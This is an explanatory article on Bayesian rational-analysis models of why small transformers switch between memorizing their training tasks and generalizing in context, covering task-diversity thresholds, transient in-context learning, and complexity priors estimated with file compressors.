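# Rational-analysis models of how networks choose between memorizing and generalizing in-context strategies

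## What happens when a network can either memorize its training tasks or learn from context?

In-context learning happens when a network uses the content of its input sequence to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A language model given the lines "cat: gato", "dog: perro" and "house:" will probably continue with "casa". The prompt doesn't name the task, but the two examples indicate that the answer should be in Spanish. With French examples, the same weights would have produced French. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives a programming example, in which a model writing a new file for a software project can match the style and content of the files already in its context.

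A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can make predictions from its context in two ways. It may have memorized its training tasks and use the context only to identify which one it is seeing. Or it may estimate the task from the examples in the context, which also works for tasks it never met in training. Each way is a strategy, a rule that maps a context to a prediction, and researchers identify a network's strategy from its behavior. They use rational-analysis models to try to explain which strategy a network ends up with, and when it switches, by working out what an ideal learner with limited resources would do in its place. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) presents a quantitative model of this kind, meant to explain two experimental findings from 2023.

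### The shared experimental design

Researchers study this question with small, artificial sets of tasks, because nobody can list the tasks in ordinary text or say which ones are new. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the common setup. The experimenter chooses a distribution over possible tasks and draws a fixed set of D training tasks from it. D is called the task diversity. The network trains for N steps. At each step, it learns to predict what comes next in new sequences generated from randomly chosen training tasks. The experimenter then tests the network on new sequences from the training tasks, and separately on sequences from tasks newly drawn from the original distribution.

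In the simplest case, each task is an urn of coloured balls, each sequence is a series of draws with replacement, and the network predicts the colour of the next ball. Suppose the network is trained on D = 2 urns, one 80% red and the other 50% red, and then tested on a new urn that is 20% red. The context shows two red balls in ten draws. A memorizing network predicts as if the draws came from one of the two training urns. The 50% red urn fits the draws far better, so the network puts the chance of red at about 50%. A generalizing network uses the counts in the context and gives a much lower chance, close to the observed 20%.

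On the two training urns, the memorizing network has the advantage instead, because it needs only enough balls to tell one urn from the other, while the generalizing network needs many draws before its estimate settles. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) describe the same tradeoff in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. In their setting, identifying a known source takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one, but the network has to encode every known source in its weights.

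"Memorizing" here means memorizing the training tasks. A memorizing network can still handle new sequences, provided that they come from one of those tasks. The ideal version of this strategy is the memorizing predictor, M, which is the Bayes-optimal predictor whose prior (its assumption about which tasks exist and how common each one is) covers only the D training tasks. The generalizing predictor, G, is the Bayes-optimal predictor whose prior is the full distribution from which the experimenter drew those tasks. On the training tasks, no predictor can do better on average than M.

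### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training tasks, D, in a linear regression problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. An example paired a random input $x$, also eight numbers, with an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. A context held up to 16 examples of one task, and the network predicted each output from the pairs before it. The base transformer had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all. That total stayed fixed as D increased, so the network saw fewer sequences per task.

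With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like M, close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved from M towards G, which in this problem is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits $w$ to the examples while keeping its entries small. At $2^{15}$ tasks (32,768), the network did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks placed midway between pairs of training tasks. By then, its training loss, the average error that training is meant to reduce, was higher than M's would have been.

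That drift is gradual. Raventós and colleagues spoke of a threshold because the effect of more data reversed as the number of tasks grew. Up to a point between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, extra sequences from each task pushed the network towards memorizing. Beyond it, they brought the network closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new tasks, although one would expect them to favor memorizing at any D. The turning point was the same whether the researchers doubled the batch size or the number of steps.

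The high-diversity networks might not have trained long enough to memorize. To check, the team trained a smaller transformer, with 4 layers and a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, for 2 million steps instead of 500,000. The threshold did not move. With up to about a thousand tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and the step at which it began to move away grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$. With more tasks than that, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended, although the formula predicts that it would have begun to move away by then. A longer run might still have changed the result, and whether the threshold is permanent remains in dispute.

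Another possible explanation is that the network stores all D tasks imprecisely, and the imprecision happens to help on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues also tested this, by replacing each stored task in M with a cloud of similar tasks and tuning the width of the clouds for the best score on new tasks. The trained transformer still beat this predictor. So the network seems to do something other than recall its tasks imprecisely, though the test covers only this one form of imprecision.

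The threshold also depends on the problem and the network. It rose from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ as the lists grew from 8 numbers to 16 and 32, much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. Adding layers or width raised it for the small transformer, but adding width made no difference for the base one.

### In-context learning that fades

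Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that training time also matters. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from different alphabets, with 1,600 character classes and 20 images of each. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled query image, whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight images belonged to the query's class, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But every class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the labels and ignore the examples in the context. Answering from associations stored in the weights during training is called in-weights learning.

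Memorizing and learning from context both give the right answer on every training sequence, so training accuracy doesn't show which one a network uses. Two tests can distinguish them. The first shows images from two classes and randomly reassigns the labels 0 and 1 to those classes for each sequence, so only the context helps and chance accuracy is 50%. The second keeps the training labels but leaves the query's class out of the context, so only stored associations help.

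Most runs of the 12-layer network lasted 50 million steps. Accuracy on the context-only test rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on the other test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments led by Stephanie Chan in 2022 used the same settings but stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning had looked permanent. The loss of a generalizing strategy that a network acquired earlier in training is now called transience.

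The network could have kept learning from context, since every training context contained what it needed. Network depth had no consistent effect on the decline. With the total held at 256,000 labelled images, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 classes of 20 images than with 1,600 classes of 160. This fits the regression finding that more varied training favours generalization. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least for as long as the runs lasted.

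Singh and colleagues ran each condition with only two random seeds, and none of their networks was a language model. They saw the same fading when they replaced the images with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models, but the task was still matching items to labels. Language models train on far more varied data, and the paper's results suggest that this variety would at least delay the fading.

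### Later sightings

Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced both effects in three settings: the urns, linear regression, and a classification task in the style of the Omniglot experiment. They count in-weights learning as a case of memorizing, and copying from the context as a case of generalizing. The match is a little loose, because a memorizing network in the regression problem still uses the context to identify the task, whereas in-weights learning ignores the examples in the context. But both depend on a stored list that covers only the training material, which is the similarity the comparison relies on.

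Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The networks ended up memorizing when trained on few chains and generalizing when trained on many. At intermediate numbers, they generalized for a while and later memorized. A single plot of the networks' behavior against the number of chains (D) and training time therefore shows both the threshold for generalization and its transience.

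Other studies have examined these effects in different settings. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a study of in-context classification, reports the slow decline in a problem with five classes and 30 labelled examples per context. In the mathematically tractable network of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. Turnbull and Simon find that kernel machines, an older type of learner that combines a fixed set of features, also generalize first and then memorize. With 16 regression tasks, the kernel machine's error on new tasks fell and then rose as the training set grew. That result is hard to reconcile with explanations that rely on details specific to transformers.

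### Three puzzles

Training rewards a network only for its predictions on the D training tasks, and M is the best possible predictor for those. Yet networks sometimes settle on a strategy that fits the training data worse, which Turnbull and Simon call "rather paradoxical". Limited capacity may be part of the reason when D is very large, but in the transient cases the same network later memorizes the same tasks, so it has enough capacity to store them. Wurgaft and colleagues add that countless predictors fit the training data worse than M, and limited capacity does not explain why the network learns the one that matches the process that generated the tasks.

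Another question is why the generalizing strategy comes first, since networks do not always learn in this order. In grokking, they memorize their training examples early and find the general rule only much later. Singh and colleagues point out that transience is in a sense the opposite.

In the Omniglot experiment, the network later abandons copying from the context, even though copying already gave the right label every time. Singh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer's matching of one image to another is never perfectly sharp, so the network always gives a copied label slightly less than full probability, and a label stored in the weights can lower the loss further. They did not test this. Even if it is right, it explains only why the network eventually memorizes, not why the switch takes so long or why its timing depends on the number of tasks.

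### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Wurgaft and colleagues take up these puzzles with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probabilities of competing hypotheses. The prior is a hypothesis's probability before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data, and the posterior is the hypothesis's probability once the data are taken into account. With two hypotheses, A and B, the rule is easiest to use in the form of odds:

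$$\underbrace{\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

In the two-urn example, urn A has 80% red balls and urn B has 50%. Someone picks an urn out of sight and is known to pick B four times as often as A, so the prior odds of A to B are 1 to 4. Three draws all come up red. The probability of that result is 0.8³ = 0.512 with urn A and 0.5³ = 0.125 with urn B, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.1. Multiplying by the prior odds gives posterior odds of about 1.02 to 1, which means the three red draws almost exactly cancel the prior preference for B.

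Each further red ball multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.6, while the prior stays fixed. After ten reds in a row, those odds are about 27 to 1. If the prior had favoured B more strongly, A would have taken more draws to become the likelier option, but it would still have done so as long as the draws kept favouring A.

The posterior also determines the best prediction. After three reds the two urns are about equally probable, so the chance that the next ball is red is about 65%, the average of 80% and 50% weighted by those probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to training, with M and G as the hypotheses and the training sequences as the data.

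### Rational analysis

The other ingredient, rational analysis, comes from cognitive psychology. Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, proposed predicting behaviour by treating it as the best response to an environment, given a goal and some limits on computation. The theorist specifies the goal, models the environment, assumes as little as possible about the computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour and compares it with experiments, revising the assumptions if the predictions miss. Human memory was one of Anderson's main cases. *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* compares memory to a library search. The memory system estimates the odds that each memory is needed, from past use and present cues, and stops searching when the expected effort of examining another item exceeds the expected loss from missing it. From this model and statistics on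 library lending, Anderson derived the familiar curves of practice and forgetting without describing any mechanism in the brain. He treated optimality as an empirical hypothesis to be judged by its predictions, and did not assume that evolution always optimizes.

When rational analysis is applied to a neural network, the environment is the distribution of training data, the goal is the training objective, and the computational limits are whatever biases the architecture and training algorithm impose. Researchers design the environment in these experiments and know it exactly, which makes the old criticism that a theorist could invent an environment to suit the results much weaker. But nobody can determine the computational limits from the experiment's design, so the theorist has to assume a form for them.

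## What are the two strategies, and how is a network compared with them?

The memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G follow the same procedure, and differ only in which tasks they count as possible. Each one works out how probable every candidate task is given the context, and then averages the candidates' predictions, using those probabilities as weights. Statisticians call the result a posterior predictive distribution. For M, the candidates are the D training tasks, $w_1, \dots, w_D$:

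$$M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p(w_d \mid s_{<i})\, f_{w_d}(s_i \mid s_{<i})$$

Here $s_{<i}$ is the context, $s_i$ is the next item, and $f_w$ is the probability that task $w$ gives to that item. Training picks every task equally often, so a task's weight is proportional to the probability it gives to the context. For G, the candidates are all the tasks that the experimenter could have drawn, and an integral replaces the sum:

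$$G(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \int p(w \mid s_{<i})\, f_w(s_i \mid s_{<i})\, dw$$

The weights in G start from the full distribution of tasks, so G does not depend on which D tasks the experimenter draws. Both predictors are formulas that researchers can compute without training anything. Wurgaft and colleagues give exact versions for three settings.

### Balls and Urns

With $m$ types of ball, each urn amounts to a list of $m$ proportions that add up to 1. The experimenter draws each urn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible mix of proportions equally likely. Suppose the context has $t$ draws, of which $n_k$ are of type $k$. M predicts type $k$ with probability

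$$M(k) = \frac{\sum_d w_d^{(k)} L_d}{\sum_d L_d}, \qquad L_d = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \left(w_d^{(j)}\right)^{n_j}$$

where $w_d^{(k)}$ is the proportion of type $k$ in urn $d$, and $L_d$ is the probability of the observed draws if they came from that urn. G needs only the counts:

$$G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{t + m}$$

This is the observed frequency after adding one imaginary ball of each type. With no draws, it gives every type probability $1/m$. The appendix of Wurgaft and colleagues has the sequence length alone as the denominator, but the probabilities would then add up to more than 1 (1.0625 for 8 types and 128 draws). Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the same setting, which they call the "random topic model", and derive the rule with $t + m$ as the denominator.

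Suppose there are two types, red and blue, and two training urns with red probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Ten draws from a new urn give 5 red and 5 blue. The probability of that sequence is 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ for the first urn, or about 0.0000059, and 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁵ for the second, or about 0.00041. The second number is about 69 times as large, so M puts about 98.6% of its weight on the second urn. M therefore predicts red with probability 0.986 × 0.3 + 0.014 × 0.9, or about 0.31. G predicts red with probability (5 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.5.

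More draws wouldn't correct M's prediction. After 50 red and 50 blue, M would put nearly all its weight on the second urn and predict 0.30. But if the ten balls had been 9 red and 1 blue, drawn from the first training urn, M would predict 0.90, which is correct to two decimal places, and G would predict 0.83.

Cagnetta and Christensen work out how fast each predictor improves as the context grows. To identify one of D known urns, M needs a number of draws that grows as $\log D$, so going from 32 urns to 8,192 multiplies the draws needed by only about 2.6. M's remaining error then shrinks exponentially. G must estimate $m - 1$ separate proportions. On a new urn, its excess loss over a predictor that has the true proportions is roughly $(m-1)/2t$ in long contexts, so halving the excess takes twice as many draws.

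They also trained one-layer transformers on urns with 64 ball types and sequences of 128 draws. With 32 training urns, the network's loss on those urns matched M's at each position, but on new urns it did worse than a predictor that gives all 64 types equal probability. With 8,192 training urns, its loss followed G's on both training and new urns. These results support M and G as descriptions of the two extremes, using each predictor's actual loss rather than a score that already assumes them.

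### Linear regression

Wurgaft and colleagues took this setting, with its hidden lists of numbers $w$, from Raventós and colleagues. Each list has $m$ entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise in the outputs has variance $\sigma^2$. Training penalizes squared error, so the best prediction is the average of the posterior predictive distribution. Both predictors therefore estimate $w$ from the context and multiply the estimate by the new input. M takes a weighted average of the stored lists:

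$$\hat{w}_M = \frac{\sum_d e^{-E_d/2\sigma^2}\, w_d}{\sum_d e^{-E_d/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_d = \sum_{c} (y_c - w_d \cdot x_c)^2$$

$E_d$ is the total squared error of stored task $d$ on the examples in the context. A task's weight falls exponentially as its error grows, and the weights become more unequal as the noise decreases.

G is ridge regression. With the context's inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$ and its outputs in a list $y$, the estimate is

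$$\hat{w}_G = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The ridge rule follows from the setup's two normal distributions, one for the noise and one, centred on zero, for the entries of $w$. Together they make a candidate $w$ less probable as its squared error on the examples or its own squared size grows. Ridge regression finds the most probable $w$ by minimizing the sum of these two penalties. With normal distributions, the most probable value is also the average, so it gives the best prediction. Noisier examples are weaker evidence and should leave the estimate closer to zero, so the penalty on size has strength $\sigma^2$.

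For example, let $w$ be a single number, with stored tasks 2 and −1 and noise variance 0.25. The context holds one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The two tasks have squared errors of 1 and 4, so M puts 99.8% of its weight on the first and estimates a slope of about 1.99. Ridge regression estimates 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, slightly below the slope of 1 that fits the example exactly. With an empty context, M would estimate 0.5, the average of its stored tasks, and ridge regression would estimate 0.

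Wurgaft and colleagues set the noise variance to $m/256$, so the noise grows with the signal as the lists get longer. For lists of eight numbers, the variance is about 0.03, an eighth of the 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used. With less noise, M can identify a stored task from fewer examples, and ridge regression shrinks its estimates less. The thresholds in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even where the task lists have the same length.

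### Binary classification

The third setting is a simplified version of the Omniglot experiments. Each of the $D$ training tasks pairs an item, which is a list of $m$ random numbers, with a fixed label of 0 or 1. To build a sequence, the experimenter draws items from the training set, allowing repeats, and shows a noisy version of each next to its label. The sequence ends with the query, another noisy version of one of those items, whose label the network must predict. The network trains only on that last label.

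M compares the query $q$ with every stored item $w_d$ and ignores the context. G compares the query with every noisy item $v_c$ in the context and ignores the stored list. At the noise level that Wurgaft and colleagues used throughout, their formulas give these weights:

$$\text{M: } \exp\!\left(-1.5\,m\,\left\|q - \tfrac{w_d}{\sqrt{1.5}}\right\|^2\right) \qquad \text{G: } \exp\!\left(-0.9\,m\,\left\|q - \tfrac{v_c}{1.5}\right\|^2\right)$$

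In both cases, the predicted probability of label 1 is the share of the total weight on items with that label. G is thus a noisy copying rule that takes its answer mostly from the context items most like the query. G's smaller coefficient, 0.9 compared with M's 1.5, makes its matching less sharp. M compares a noisy query with a clean stored item, while G compares two noisy versions, which can differ a good deal even when they come from the same item.

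This M is not quite the best predictor for the training sequences. The query always comes from an item in the context, so a predictor that used both the stored list and the context could rule out stored items that don't appear there. This would help most when D is much larger than the number of items in a sequence. The version that ignores the context corresponds to in-weights learning. Wurgaft and colleagues test for it much as the Omniglot experiments did, by leaving the query's item out of the context.

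### Relative distance

To place a trained network $h$ between the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues run all three on the same sequences and measure how far apart their predictions are. In regression, the distance $d$ is the mean squared difference. In the other two settings, it is a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over both directions. The relative distance is

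$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

A network that predicts exactly like G scores 0, and one that predicts exactly like M scores 1. In the urn example, M assigns red a probability of 0.31 and G assigns it 0.5, so a network that assigns it 0.45 would score about 0.25. The actual comparisons use 500 sequences from training tasks or 500 from new tasks.

The score assumes that the network's predictions are a weighted average of M's and G's. With squared error, a network that gives M 30% of the weight and G 70% scores exactly 0.3. The KL version gives nearly the same answer when M and G are close together. If the network's predictions are not a weighted average, the score can still be computed but is harder to interpret. For example, a score of 0.5 means only that the network is equally far from both predictors, so it could be an even mixture of the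 two or doing something unrelated.

A network can also lie beyond one end of the line. If the network in the urn example gave red a probability of 0.6, the formula would return about −0.51. Wurgaft and colleagues clamp such values, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. They report that these values are fairly rare but do occur early in regression training, when a network may output the same average answer whatever the context. After clamping, a network that overshoots G looks the same on the map as one that matches it exactly.

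Relative distance can also rise while the network moves closer to G. In some regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors but approached M faster, so the score rose. With thousands of training tasks, many stored tasks resemble any new one, and M's predictions approach G's. The score's denominator is then small, so small errors in the network's predictions can change the score a lot. Wurgaft and colleagues also plot the absolute distances, so readers can check for both effects.

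The formula also works only with exactly two candidate predictors. That suits these three settings, but Gibson and colleagues had to compare their Markov-chain networks against four predictors.

### The training runs and the map

The networks are small transformers built on GPT-NeoX, an open-source design for language models. They have an internal width of 64, and the urn networks have a single layer. In the main experiments, each network trained for 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The regression networks trained on 128 sequences per step, or 12.8 million in all, a tenth as many as Raventós and colleagues used for their base transformer.

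Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with tasks of different sizes and contexts of different lengths. They also varied the width of the network's feed-forward layers (the parts that process each position separately) from 32 to 512.

| Setting | Numbers per task ($m$) | Context lengths | Distance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and Urns | 8, 12, 16 | 128, 256, 320 draws | symmetrized KL |
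| Linear regression | 8, 12, 16 | 16, 32, 64 examples | mean squared error |
| Binary classification | 8, 16 | 128, 256, 384 items | symmetrized KL |

For each combination, they trained 11 networks, doubling the task diversity D from one network to the next, from 4 to 4,096. They measured relative distance repeatedly during training and plotted it as a map, with training time N on one axis and D on the other. There are 72 maps.

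Each map has two main regions. The network behaves like M almost from the start of training when D is small, and like G, often until the run ends, when D is large. The boundary slopes because networks trained on more tasks take longer to switch from G to M.

As with the Markov chains, a single map shows both the task-diversity effect and transience. At an intermediate D, the crossover time, N*, is when the relative distance reaches 0.5 as the network moves from G to M. In classification, transience appears only in a narrow band, often in just one or two of the 11 networks.

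Neither predictor alone describes the network well near the boundary. Neither works at the very start of training either, because an untrained network does not generalize. To decide when the comparison becomes meaningful, Wurgaft and colleagues find the mixture of M and G that is closest to the network's outputs and measure the remaining error. They apply their Bayesian model only once that error is at most 20% of the way from its lowest value to its highest. This excludes the part of training where the line assumption fails most badly. But the cutoff is relative to the range of observed errors, so the remaining networks may not be close to the line.

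Another limit is the range of D, which stops at $2^{12}$ tasks, well short of the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for their base transformer. The maps show the transition clearly for these networks and run lengths, but give little evidence about what happens with tens of thousands of tasks.

### Looking behind the predictions

Two learners can make the same average prediction while holding different beliefs about the task. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example from regression with two hidden numbers, $w$. After one example with $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, one prior gives a smooth spread of beliefs around $w = (0.5, 0.5)$. Another prior, which favours values of $w$ that contain zeros, gives a differently shaped spread with the same average. For the new input $(1, -1)$, both learners predict 0 on average, but the smooth spread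 makes values near 0 the most likely, while the other puts most of the probability on two peaks, one on each side of 0. A comparison based on mean squared error can't distinguish these learners.

They instead let the network continue the sequence many times and infer the task from each completed sequence. For an urn, the estimate is the proportion of red balls in a long continuation. The distribution of these estimates approximates the network's posterior over tasks, or its prior if the context starts empty. In the example with 5 red and 5 blue balls, continuations from M would settle near 30% red about 98.6% of the time and near 90% red otherwise. Continuations from G would settle at proportions spread smoothly around 50%.

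Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a network trained on sequences of zeros and ones, with a uniform prior on the probability of a one. Given a context of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the network's continuations closely matched the correct posterior. They then applied the method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains, changing the regression network to output a full distribution instead of a single number. The networks' implied beliefs shifted from M's to G's as the number of tasks increased, and at intermediate numbers of tasks they moved from G's to M's during training.

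## How does the rational-analysis model weigh the two strategies?

Wurgaft and colleagues predict a trained network's output by taking a weighted average of the outputs of the memorizing predictor, M, and the generalizing predictor, G:

$$h_{\text{pred}}(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = p_M\, M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) + (1 - p_M)\, G(s_i \mid s_{<i})$$

The weight $p_M$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing strategy M after training, so it depends on the training time N and the task diversity D. Relative distance estimates the same weight from a trained network's outputs, so the rational-analysis model's $p_M$ should match it.

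The model is hierarchical because M and G are themselves Bayesian averages over tasks. The context changes the probabilities of the tasks within each predictor, while training changes the probabilities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues keep the predictor probabilities fixed once training ends, although a fuller Bayesian treatment would let the context change them too.

To find $p_M$, they start from Bayes' rule in its odds form and take natural logarithms, so that the prior odds and the likelihood ratio add instead of multiplying. The log posterior odds of M, written $\eta$, come out as

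$$\eta(N, D) = \underbrace{\gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D)}_{\text{evidence from training}} - \underbrace{\ln 2 \left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)}_{\text{complexity term}}$$

$\Delta L$ is the loss gap, which is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure how complex the two predictors are. A sigmoid function turns the log odds back into a probability:

$$p_M = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$$

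When $\eta$ is 0, the two predictors get equal weight. At $\eta = 5$, M has 99.3% of the weight, and at $\eta = -5$ it has 0.7%.

Researchers can compute the loss gap and the two complexities from the predictors, without training a network. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the trained networks. Wurgaft and colleagues choose the three values that bring the predicted outputs closest to the networks' outputs, and use the same values for all 11 networks in a map.

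### Evidence from the training data

In the urn and classification settings, a predictor's loss on a sequence is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answers. The loss gap is therefore the average amount by which each new observation raises the log odds of M. With a gap of 0.05, 200 observations would raise an ideal learner's log odds by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000.

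Networks learn much more slowly than that. Wurgaft and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a network's loss falls as a power of training time:

$$L(N) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Here $L(\infty)$ is the loss the network would eventually reach, and $A$ sets how much excess loss it starts with. Researchers have found curves of this shape in many kinds of network. With $\alpha = 0.5$, training for 100 times as long cuts the excess loss to a tenth.

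They use this curve to define an effective sample size, $N_{\text{eff}}$, meant as the number of updates that an ideal Bayesian learner would need to achieve what the network achieves in N. They add up the excess loss over all N steps and divide the total by the average loss of a predictor, $L_Q$, where Q can be M or G:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{L_Q} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{L_Q\,(1-\alpha)}\, N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

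For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $N_{\text{eff}}$ grows more slowly than N. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, four times as much training gives a network twice as much evidence. The evidence term is the ideal learner's log likelihood ratio with N replaced by $N_{\text{eff}}$.

Statisticians sometimes discount evidence in a similar way. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) proposes raising a likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying the sample size by that power. The aim is to keep a large sample from ruling out a model that is only slightly wrong. In the network model, the corresponding power is $\gamma N^{-\alpha}$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first 10,000 training steps together count as 100 observations.

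In principle, a theory of loss curves could predict $\alpha$ instead of leaving it to be fitted. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 for networks that output probabilities through a softmax and train on cross-entropy loss, as language models do. The effective sample size would then grow as $N^{2/3}$. But the derivation requires the correct distribution to put most of its probability on a few outcomes, and many urns have no dominant colour. It also doesn't cover the regression networks, which train on squared error. Most other theories trace the exponent to power laws in the data, which the artificial tasks don't obviously contain.

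### A prior that favours short programs

The prior depends on each predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that implements it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list the results. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the formal definition and note that changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits.

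Suppose someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of K bits is $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves it. If no complete program is the beginning of another, these probabilities sum to at most 1 and can serve as a prior. Algorithmic information theory shows that the total probability of all programs with a given output is close to $2^{-K}$, where K is the length of the shortest one.

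Wurgaft and colleagues change this prior by raising K to a power:

$$p(Q) \propto 2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$$

The exponent $\beta$ is meant to allow for the difference between writing a predictor as a program and implementing it in a transformer. Suppose G takes 4,096 bits and M takes 65,536, the size of a table of 256 urns with eight 32-bit numbers each. With $\beta = 1$, the prior odds against M would be $2^{61{,}440}$ to 1, and no realistic amount of training could overcome them. With $\beta = 0.25$, the two complexities become 8 and 16, and the odds against M are only 256 to 1. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the penalty is much too strong without the exponent, so fitting the networks requires values below 1.

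The logarithm of this prior gives the complexity term. The factor $\ln 2$ is there because the prior uses powers of 2 and the log odds use natural logarithms.

If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the formula reduces to minimum description length, a standard method that chooses the model that takes the fewest bits to send someone the training data. The message has two parts, a program for one of the predictors and then the data encoded with that predictor's probabilities. M needs a longer program because the program has to contain all D tasks, but M's better predictions shorten the second part, and this reduction grows with the amount of data. G therefore takes fewer bits overall when there is little data, and M takes fewer once there is enough. Finzi and colleagues write the total as $L(H) - \log P(x \mid H)$, the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model.

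Wurgaft and colleagues use this tradeoff between loss and complexity to explain both of the 2023 findings. Early in training there is little evidence, so the prior dominates and G has most of the weight. As evidence accumulates, M overtakes G, and the network loses its ability to generalize. Adding tasks makes M's program longer and usually narrows the loss gap, so the switch comes later. If it would come only after training ends, the network appears to have settled on generalizing. The explanation assumes the preference for simplicity, whose origin is the subject of other theories.

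### Estimating complexity with file compressors

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing files. For each predictor, they bundle the Python code with any data it needs, such as M's table of urns. They remove comments and unnecessary spaces from the code and store each number in the data as its difference from the one before. They then run four standard compression programs (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and use the smallest compressed size.

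A decompressor can rebuild the bundle from the compressed file, so the file's size plus the decompressor's length is an upper limit on the bundle's complexity. G's bundle has the same size for every D, while M's grows by roughly the same number of bits for each task, which makes the complexity term increase with D.

If $K_M$ were the true Kolmogorov complexity, it would hardly grow with D. Computers draw "random" tasks with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. A short program containing the generator and the seed could rebuild the whole table of tasks, however long it was. With $K_M$ nearly constant, the model would lose much of its explanation for the task-diversity threshold.

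File compressors don't find such programs. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) lists this as a limit on compression-based estimates and gives the example of the digits of $\pi$, which a short program can generate but which look random to a compressor. Here, this failure probably makes the estimate more useful, since a transformer won't work out the seed from its training sequences either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographically secure generator looks almost completely random to any learner with a realistic limit on computing time. The compressed size is therefore better understood as a rough measure of how much a learner with limited computation would have to store.

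The measure still depends on how the data is stored in files. A table of 64-bit numbers can take nearly twice as much space as one of 32-bit numbers, though the network may need far less precision than either to tell the tasks apart. Refitting $\beta$ would compensate for some of this difference, but $\beta$ would then partly reflect how the researchers saved their data.

The estimate also leaves out PyTorch, the software library that both predictors use. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that including it would add the same large constant to both complexities without affecting the comparison. That is exactly true only if $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, complexities of 10,000 and 2,500 bits become 100 and 50 when raised to the power $\beta$, a difference of 50. Adding a million bits to both complexities reduces the difference to about 3.7. So the size of the penalty depends on which software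 the researchers count as part of the predictor.

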